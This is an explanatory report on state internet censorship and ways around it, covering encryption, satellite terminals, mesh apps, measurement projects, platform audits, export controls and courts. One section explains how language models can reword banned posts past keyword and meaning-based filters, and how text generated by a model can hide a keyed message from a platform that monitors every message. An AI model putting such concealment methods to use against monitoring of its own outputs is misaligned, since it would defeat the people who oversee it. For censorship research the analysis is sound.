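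Reading foreign news also changed what students thought. They knew more about events that China censors, trusted the government less and expected slower economic growth. On a ranking that combined all these measures, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to about the 55th. Students were also more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

Little of this knowledge spread to other students. If one student read about a censored event, a roommate's chance of answering a question about it correctly rose by 12.7 percentage points. If 5% of students read about an event and everyone lived in a room of four, learning from roommates would raise the share who know about it to only about 7%. In a simulation, Chen and Yang found that giving many more students free access would do little to change this, whereas encouraging all of them would inform almost the whole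 student body.

The participants were students at elite universities, and the experiment did not coincide with a crisis such as a mass protest in Beijing. People have more reason to look for news in a crisis, as they did when Covid broke out. The experiment still helps explain why Russia has more trouble with VPNs than China had in 2015. Many Russians already used Instagram and YouTube for entertainment, so the blocks gave even people with no interest in politics a reason to learn about VPNs. A government that removes only political posts and leaves domestic entertainment alone gives most people no such reason. Better selective censorship could therefore limit circumvention by keeping demand for VPNs low.

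### Encryption and the ways around it

With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp uses for messages, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company that carries the message cannot read it, and neither can a language model on the company's servers or a filter on the network. Encryption does not usually hide who wrote to whom and when, and that information may be enough for the police to find the organisers of a protest. It also does not protect public posts, which anyone can read.

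A government can get around encryption by having software check messages on the phone before the app encrypts them. The Chinese video network YY already has an app that compares chats with lists of forbidden words on the user's device. When the app finds a match, it sends the company the text and the identities of both people (Zhang and Sastry, 2025, *Censorship Chokepoints*). Modern phones can run small language models, which could apply a written rule instead of a word list. At a false positive rate of 1%, checking 100 million harmless private messages a day would send a million of them to the censor.

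Other software on a phone can collect data too. In 2021 China's police ministry released an anti-fraud app that can access call records and identify which mobile base stations a phone is using. The app was officially voluntary, but some local governments pressured residents and students to install it. Zhang and Sastry also cite research finding that several popular Chinese browsers sent users' browsing activity to the companies behind them, even in private mode. A VPN does not prevent this, because the browser has access to the page before the VPN encrypts anything.

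Police can also read encrypted chats by seizing a phone and making its owner unlock it. Disappearing messages limit what the police find, but only if the people in the chat turned that setting on before the arrest.

Informants inside a group can read its encrypted messages without any technical skill, and the risk of including one grows quickly with the size of the group. If one person in 500 is an informant and people join at random, a group of 10 has a 2% chance of including one, a group of 200 has a 33% chance and a group of 1,000 has an 86% chance. Encryption therefore protects a small circle of organisers much better than it protects a channel meant to bring thousands of people onto the street.

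The simplest way for a state to get around encryption is to move people to a messenger it can inspect. Since September 2025, Russia has required sellers to install the messenger Max on new phones. Max had no end-to-end encryption at launch, and Hendrix reports that Freedom House describes it as loaded with surveillance features. The Levada Center found that by July 2026 about a tenth of Russians got news from channels on Max, roughly as many as still got it from Telegram, and that trust in those Max channels was rising. The channels are public, so the poll does not measure how many people have moved private conversations to Max. People who distrust Max may still have to use it if their employer or their child's school does.

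### Satellite terminals

A satellite terminal avoids the domestic network by exchanging data with a satellite, which passes it to a ground station that can be in another country. An order to local operators therefore has no effect on the connection. For this reason, Jennifer Brody of Freedom House recommends expanding satellite internet so that no government can impose a total blackout.

The main limitation of smuggled satellite terminals is how few people they reach. If smugglers brought 50,000 terminals into a country of 90 million people and each served 20 people, only about 1% of the population would be online through them. A Starlink terminal costs a few hundred dollars where the company sells it legally, usually plus a monthly fee, and black-market buyers pay extra for the smuggler's risk.

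But a few terminals can be enough to get evidence out. At an upload speed of 10 megabits per second, a terminal can send a 20-megabyte video in 16 seconds, or about 5,400 videos a day. Even if jamming cut its capacity by 90%, it could still send 540 a day. Satellite links are therefore a much bigger threat to a government that wants to hide killings than to one that wants to stop a crowd from organising.

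Jamming drowns out either the satellite's signal or the GPS signal that the terminal uses to find its position. A jammer covers a limited area, so a government has to place many of them or concentrate on the districts it cares about most. Iran made using Starlink a crime punishable by prison in 2025 and jammed the service during its January 2026 blackout. A terminal needs a clear view of the sky and gives off radio signals, so the police may be able to find it. Its owner takes most of the risk for a connection that also benefits everyone who borrows it.

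Satellite users also depend on the company that provides the service. It can switch off terminals in a particular country, and may agree to do so if it wants a licence to sell there.

### Mesh apps

A mesh app needs no internet connection or mobile signal, so turning off the mobile network does not stop it. It sends a message over Bluetooth to any nearby phone that has the same app, and that phone passes it on. The app is usually free.

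Each jump covers only a short distance, so the app needs many users close together. Suppose the range is 30 metres and 1% of people have the app. In a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, each user would have an average of 0.14 other users in range, and most messages would reach no one. A message can spread across the city only when each phone has about 4.5 others in range, so about a third of residents would need to run the app. In a crowd of 10,000 people on a square 100 metres wide, 1% would be enough, because each phone would have dozens of others in range, or at least a dozen near the edge.

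People can also carry messages across a city as they move around, but a message that arrives hours later is little use to someone deciding whether to join a march.

Mesh apps therefore work best among people who have already gathered. People in a crowd can use them to share which street the police have closed, but the apps are much less useful for bringing the crowd together. They can also be insecure. Protesters in Hong Kong used the mesh app Bridgefy in 2019, and in 2020 cryptographers at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that attackers could read its messages and track its users. The developers later changed the encryption. Even with good encryption, a police officer in the crowd can install the app and read any message sent to everyone.

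### Rewording posts with a language model

Language models can also help people get past filters. Someone whose post contains a forbidden phrase can ask a model to reword it, which takes almost no effort. This works well against keyword lists, including those Chinese chatbots still use.

Using a language model to reword a banned post works less well against a filter that classifies posts by meaning. Suppose such a filter catches 90% of the versions of a call to protest. If its errors were independent, someone who posted 20 versions would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that recognises one version will probably recognise most of the others. Platforms that score their users would also restrict the account long before the twentieth attempt. Censors can also use a model to write thousands of versions of a banned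 post in advance and train a cheap classifier on them.

A speaker could test each version of a post on a model at home before publishing it. This helps only if that model makes the same mistakes as the platform's filter, whose rules and thresholds are secret.

Models are more useful to people who can agree on a secret key beforehand. Lantern summarises a method that hides a message in text generated by a language model, such as a chatty paragraph about the weather. A censor without the key has no practical way to distinguish the paragraph from the model's ordinary output. Two organisers could therefore exchange plans on a platform that monitors every message, unless the platform blocked all machine-written text or the police seized one of their phones.

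A public call to protest cannot use this method, because thousands of strangers would need the key and the censor could get it as easily as they could. The words have to make sense to people who have never been in contact with the author, so a good enough model will be able to interpret them too. The advantage in rewording therefore passes from speakers to censors once platforms replace word lists with filters that interpret text about as well as the public does, except when a joke or symbol is brand new.

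## Exposing hidden censorship, and pressure on those who supply it

A circumvention tool is useful only to people who know that something is missing. Three projects do much of the work of detecting censorship by testing networks around the world for interference and publishing the results. None of them can detect censorship within a platform.

| Project | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
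| OONI | Volunteers' devices try to open websites and apps | Networks without volunteers, and sites nobody thinks to test |
| Censored Planet | Researchers send requests from abroad to servers inside a country | Filters that only home users' traffic passes through |
| IODA | Software looks for regions or networks that drop off the internet | Blocks on single sites, and many partial shutdowns |

### Tests of the network

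OONI, the Open Observatory of Network Interference, offers a free app that tests whether websites are blocked. If a volunteer in Moscow tests a news site, the app looks up the site's address, connects to it, sets up encryption and requests the page. A computer on an uncensored network does the same, and the software compares the results. OONI marks a site as "confirmed blocked" only if the internet provider returns a page announcing the block or an address that OONI already associates with censorship. Any other suspicious difference counts as an "anomaly". Most real blocks fall into this group, but so do crashed servers and sites that show different pages in different countries. A single anomaly is therefore weak evidence of blocking, but the evidence is much stronger if the same failure recurs every day on one network.

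Researchers can misattribute even a confirmed block. One test appeared to show that Australia blocked the BBC, because the volunteer's device was looking up addresses through a Russian provider. OONI's results identify the network where a block occurs, but not who ordered it. To attribute it to a government, researchers need other evidence, such as a published order or the same block appearing on competing providers at once.

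Censored Planet measures censorship without volunteers. In one of its tests, a computer abroad contacts an ordinary web server inside the country and asks for a sensitive site that the server does not host. The server should reply with its usual error. If the connection breaks or a block page comes back, something along the way reacted to the site's name. The project checks about 2,000 sites a week from more than 95,000 locations. *Censored Planet* (Sundara Raman, Shenoy and colleagues, 2020) reports 15 major censorship events detected in 20 months, two-thirds of them previously unreported. To avoid endangering ordinary people, the project tests only servers that belong to internet infrastructure. But Russia's filters sit close to home users, so a request to a provider's server may never pass through one. The techniques also cannot distinguish a national policy from a block that the server's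 operator has set up.

IODA uses several signals to look for internet outages. APNIC's *IODA* (2024) describes the main ones: whether networks are still announcing their addresses, whether devices answer test messages, and how much stray traffic reaches about 500,000 unused addresses. IODA also uses Google's figures on how much people use Google services. A sharp drop in several signals at once is good evidence of an outage, but not of its cause. Papua New Guinea lost much of its internet connection for nearly a day in January 2024, probably because rioters had damaged equipment.

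IODA is best at detecting total blackouts. When Pakistan's interior ministry ordered a shutdown of mobile networks on election day in February 2024, IODA's software raised no alert, partly because phones do not usually answer test messages. *Gaps in the Record* (Cheek, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) compared IODA's list of outages with Access Now's list of national shutdowns. IODA had documented at least one national shutdown in 18 of the 30 countries where Access Now reported them in 2021, but in only 7 of 34 in 2024.

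Some of the shutdowns missing from IODA's list happened during wars, when damaged networks lose connectivity gradually. Others affected only certain operators. In Senegal in 2023, two operators' traffic fell almost to zero while the largest operator's continued, and most of IODA's signals barely changed. In Sudan in 2022, web traffic collapsed for about two hours a day, but the network kept responding to test messages. IODA's staff also missed a few cases, including ones in Iran and Sierra Leone, even though the software had raised alerts. Anyone relying on IODA's list alone would have seen fewer national shutdowns after 2021 and might have concluded that governments were replacing them with other methods.

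### Looking inside platforms

When a platform hides a post, it leaves no trace on the network, because the site still loads normally. Researchers have five main ways to look for this kind of suppression.

Researchers can test for hidden censorship by posting or sending the same material from paired accounts that differ in one respect. Citizen Lab did this with Chinese and foreign WeChat accounts. The tests are cheap, but new accounts have few followers, and a platform may suspend a group of accounts that behave alike.

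Deletion archives save posts and check later whether they are still online. Weiboscope, a project at the University of Hong Kong, used Weibo's error messages to distinguish posts removed by censors from posts deleted by their users. Archives miss more posts when censorship is faster. An archive that collects new posts every ten minutes catches nearly all the posts that human censors delete hours later, but only about one in ten of those that software deletes within a minute. Archives cannot detect downranking, because the post stays online.

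Users can also donate data, for instance by installing a browser extension that records which posts appear in their feeds. This is a good way to detect downranking. Suppose a platform normally shows a post to 30% of an author's followers, and 100 of those followers donate their data. About 30 of them should see each post, so a post that reaches only three stands out. But platforms can obstruct such projects. AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, recruited about 1,500 volunteers to study Instagram but ended the project in 2021 after Facebook objected.

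Legally required access avoids that problem. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must let researchers use public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have also been able to apply for internal data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. The law covers risks within the EU, so it does little to help researchers who study Weibo.

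Leaks are the best evidence of intent. Under TikTok moderation guidelines that the Guardian published in 2019, staff had to restrict posts about Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. They could mark some posts "visible to self", which left them online but limited their spread. TikTok's owner said it had already replaced those rules. An outside audit could have found that such posts got fewer views, but not that staff had been instructed to restrict them. Likewise, the other four methods can show that a platform suppressed something, but rarely that a government asked it to.

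### How many posts an audit needs

Suppose researchers suspect that a platform downranks posts about a protest. They publish pairs of posts, one about the protest and one about a football match, from similar accounts at the same time of day, and compare the views. Views vary enormously, so they work with the logarithm of the ratio between the two. The number of pairs they need is roughly:

7.85 × (*s* ÷ ln(1 − *d*))²

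Here *d* is the drop in reach they want to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of the log ratio when nobody interferes. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If we assume *s* is 1.5, about a third of ordinary pairs differ by a factor of more than 4.5.

| Drop in reach | Matched pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37 |
| 20% | 355 |
| 10% | 1,591 |

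A platform can make detection much harder by suppressing only some posts. Researchers would need about six pairs to notice if it cut the reach of every protest post by 90%, but about 400 if it did this to only one protest post in ten, chosen at random. A platform that used a language model to hide only the few posts rated most dangerous would therefore be harder to catch.

A clear result still would not prove censorship, because people may just prefer posts about football. Donated feeds help because they show whether the platform offered the post to followers. Researchers who test many subjects also need a stricter threshold, because at a 5% false alarm rate, about one in 20 subjects that were not suppressed will look as if they were.

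### CensorAlert

Ordinary users often notice censorship first. Researchers began investigating China's blocking of fully encrypted traffic after users reported it on a forum. But such reports are scattered across languages, chat groups and technical sites, and a few volunteers have to read them.

*CensorAlert* (Zohaib, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language-model agents to do much of this reading. The system collects items at regular intervals, such as every two hours, from measurement projects, forums, social media, research papers and the pages where users report faults in circumvention tools. A model checks whether each item concerns internet censorship, writes an English summary, and scores it from 0 to 5 on credibility, novelty, impact, timeliness and verifiability. The software combines these into one score out of ten and merges reposts and translations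 of the same report, keeping links to the originals. Readers can browse the ranked list or receive alerts by email or Telegram.

CensorAlert makes sensible use of the same cheap automated reading that helps censors, but Zohaib and colleagues report no test of its accuracy, so nobody can say how many real incidents it ranks too low. A model assigns the credibility score by reading a report, without any new measurement, and a government could post plausible false reports to discredit the list. CensorAlert also depends on somebody noticing the censorship, which makes it much better at finding blocked websites than downranked posts.

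Language models are less reliable at explaining why content was removed. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025), they sorted censored posts into given categories effectively, but human evaluators found them only moderately helpful overall, because the reasons for censorship often depend on local knowledge.

Better detection mainly increases the backlash censors face, because it makes suppression harder to deny. This happens only if people in the country hear about the suppression.

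### Sandvine and Geedge in Pakistan

Companies that sell censorship equipment are often easier to pressure than the governments that buy it. Pakistan installed a national filter in 2018 with technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). Sandvine left in 2023, and Geedge replaced it.

Accounts of why Sandvine left differ. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) attributes the departure to pressure from US sanctions, while The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025) says the company left amid growing scrutiny of its work in Pakistan. The United States added Sandvine to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, in February 2024, after Sandvine had left. The listing therefore cannot have caused the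 exit, although fear of sanctions may have contributed.

Sandvine's equipment stayed behind in Pakistan, and leaked files from the Chinese company Geedge suggest that Geedge used it. Geedge then made Pakistan's filter better at tracking traffic and blocking circumvention tools. Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, replied that any hardware Geedge reused was off-the-shelf equipment with no special capability.

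The sanctions did change Sandvine's behaviour elsewhere. When the US government removed it from the Entity List in October 2024, the company had left 32 undemocratic countries and was leaving another 24, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed the reforms but warned against removing companies from the list too early. A government that loses a supplier has to spend money and time finding a new one, and may go without updates in the meantime. In Pakistan a competitor was ready to step in, but it is unclear how many of the other countries found a replacement.

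### What export controls can reach

Geedge's system in Pakistan also used products from Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. Western governments could restrict such products, but this would hurt Geedge only if it could not easily replace them. Thales insisted that the Chinese software can work without its product, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025). *MADLink (Mandarin Translation) is Live* (2026) summarises InterSecLab's argument that export controls have the most leverage over purpose-built surveillance hardware, some of which contains components from the Taiwanese company ADLINK. Ordinary servers are much easier to buy elsewhere.

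Controls also need regular updates, because companies change their names and use new intermediaries. From 2018 to 2024, the United States added to the Entity List every 35 days on average. Koren and Spicher (2026), in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, found that it added nothing between October 2025 and late June 2026. After a trade truce with China, it also suspended for a year a rule that extended the restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones.

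None of this does much to keep language models from censors. Anyone can download the weights of capable models from DeepSeek or Meta, and no government can recall the copies. Processing posts also takes few chips. The platform in the earlier example, with 100 million posts a day, would have to process about 700,000 tokens a second. If one chip running a small model can process 20,000 tokens a second, 35 chips would be enough on average, and perhaps 100 would cover the busiest hours. Controls that make it hard to buy tens of thousands of chips for training a frontier model probably wouldn't stop a government from buying or renting 100.

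New restrictions could keep censors from using better models, which might matter for censoring satire, new slang and languages such as Uyghur. For now, export controls mostly raise the cost of filtering network traffic. Filtering equipment also makes blackouts easier to impose, so the controls may hinder shutdowns more than they hinder the software that could replace shutdowns.

AI companies can also ban accounts. A ban stops someone from using the company's model to write code, draft a sales pitch or analyse posts, and it may force them to switch to a weaker one. A ban does not affect tools that already run on other models, as OpenAI found with the monitoring tools it exposed. The company also can no longer see what the user is doing. The public reports that accompany the bans may do more good than the bans, because they show outsiders what people are trying to build.

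### Courts, licences and lenders

Courts have sometimes ended a shutdown quickly. In January 2019 Zimbabwe's High Court ruled that the minister who had ordered a shutdown during protests had no power to do so, and operators restored service. But the court objected to who had given the order, so the president could have signed the next one. Other rulings come too late to end the shutdown. In June 2020 the court of ECOWAS, a group of West African countries, ruled that Togo had violated freedom of expression by cutting the internet during protests in 2017. It awarded each claimant 2 million CFA francs, about $3,400, but such sums are tiny for a government. The rulings matter more than the money because they make shutdowns look illegitimate and give operators grounds to refuse an order. Victims of hidden censorship can rarely use the courts, because they have no order to challenge.

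Telecom licences usually oblige operators to obey government orders. A licence could instead require the government to put every order in writing, name the responsible official and make the order public. This would raise the government's risk of backlash, but a government determined to shut down the internet can ignore the licence terms. After Myanmar's coup in February 2021, the Norwegian operator Telenor published the military's shutdown orders, but within two weeks it said it could no longer do so. Telenor, which had been unusually open about the orders it received, sold its Myanmar business in 2022, and a company with links to the military became a co-owner.

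Lenders have more money at stake, but none seems to have withheld a loan over a shutdown. The closest example concerns a 2018 Tanzanian law that made it a crime to publish figures contradicting official statistics. The World Bank criticised the law and questioned whether it should keep supporting the country's statistical work, and in 2019 Tanzania removed the criminal penalties. That concession did not extend to the internet, which the government cut off during the 2025 election. A lender could apply similar pressure over shutdowns by funding a fibre network on the condition that it is kept running.

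A condition of this kind also works only against something a lender can see and price. Campaigners against shutdowns rely heavily on estimates of economic harm, such as those from NetBlocks and the Internet Society. These estimates are a weak argument against selective censorship, because in the earlier example a filter's mistakes cost sellers only about 3% of what a blackout would cost the economy. A finance minister who accepted every figure in the campaigners' reports could reasonably conclude that the country should buy a better filter. The case against selective censorship has to rest on people's rights, the abuses it hides and what the government stops learning.

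### Rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a reason when they restrict a post, including when they downrank it. X limited the visibility of an account belonging to Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, after he shared an article about an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam ruled that X had broken the law by failing to explain the restriction properly. The law makes downranking harder to deny, but Mekić had to notice the restriction before he could sue. The rule is most useful against democratic governments that pressure platforms informally, and China would have no reason to adopt it.

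Limits on automated removal raise a different cost, wages. If a person had to approve every deletion, the platform in the earlier example would need about five times as many reviewers during a protest as on an ordinary day. The rule would therefore slow censorship most when a government wanted it done quickly.

No major jurisdiction goes that far. The most relevant ruling came in April 2022, when the EU's highest court rejected Poland's challenge to a copyright law that leads platforms to filter uploads, but held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones would violate freedom of expression. That standard would rule out a crude keyword list. A language model that made fewer mistakes could meet it more easily, so the standard restricts filtering less as the software improves.
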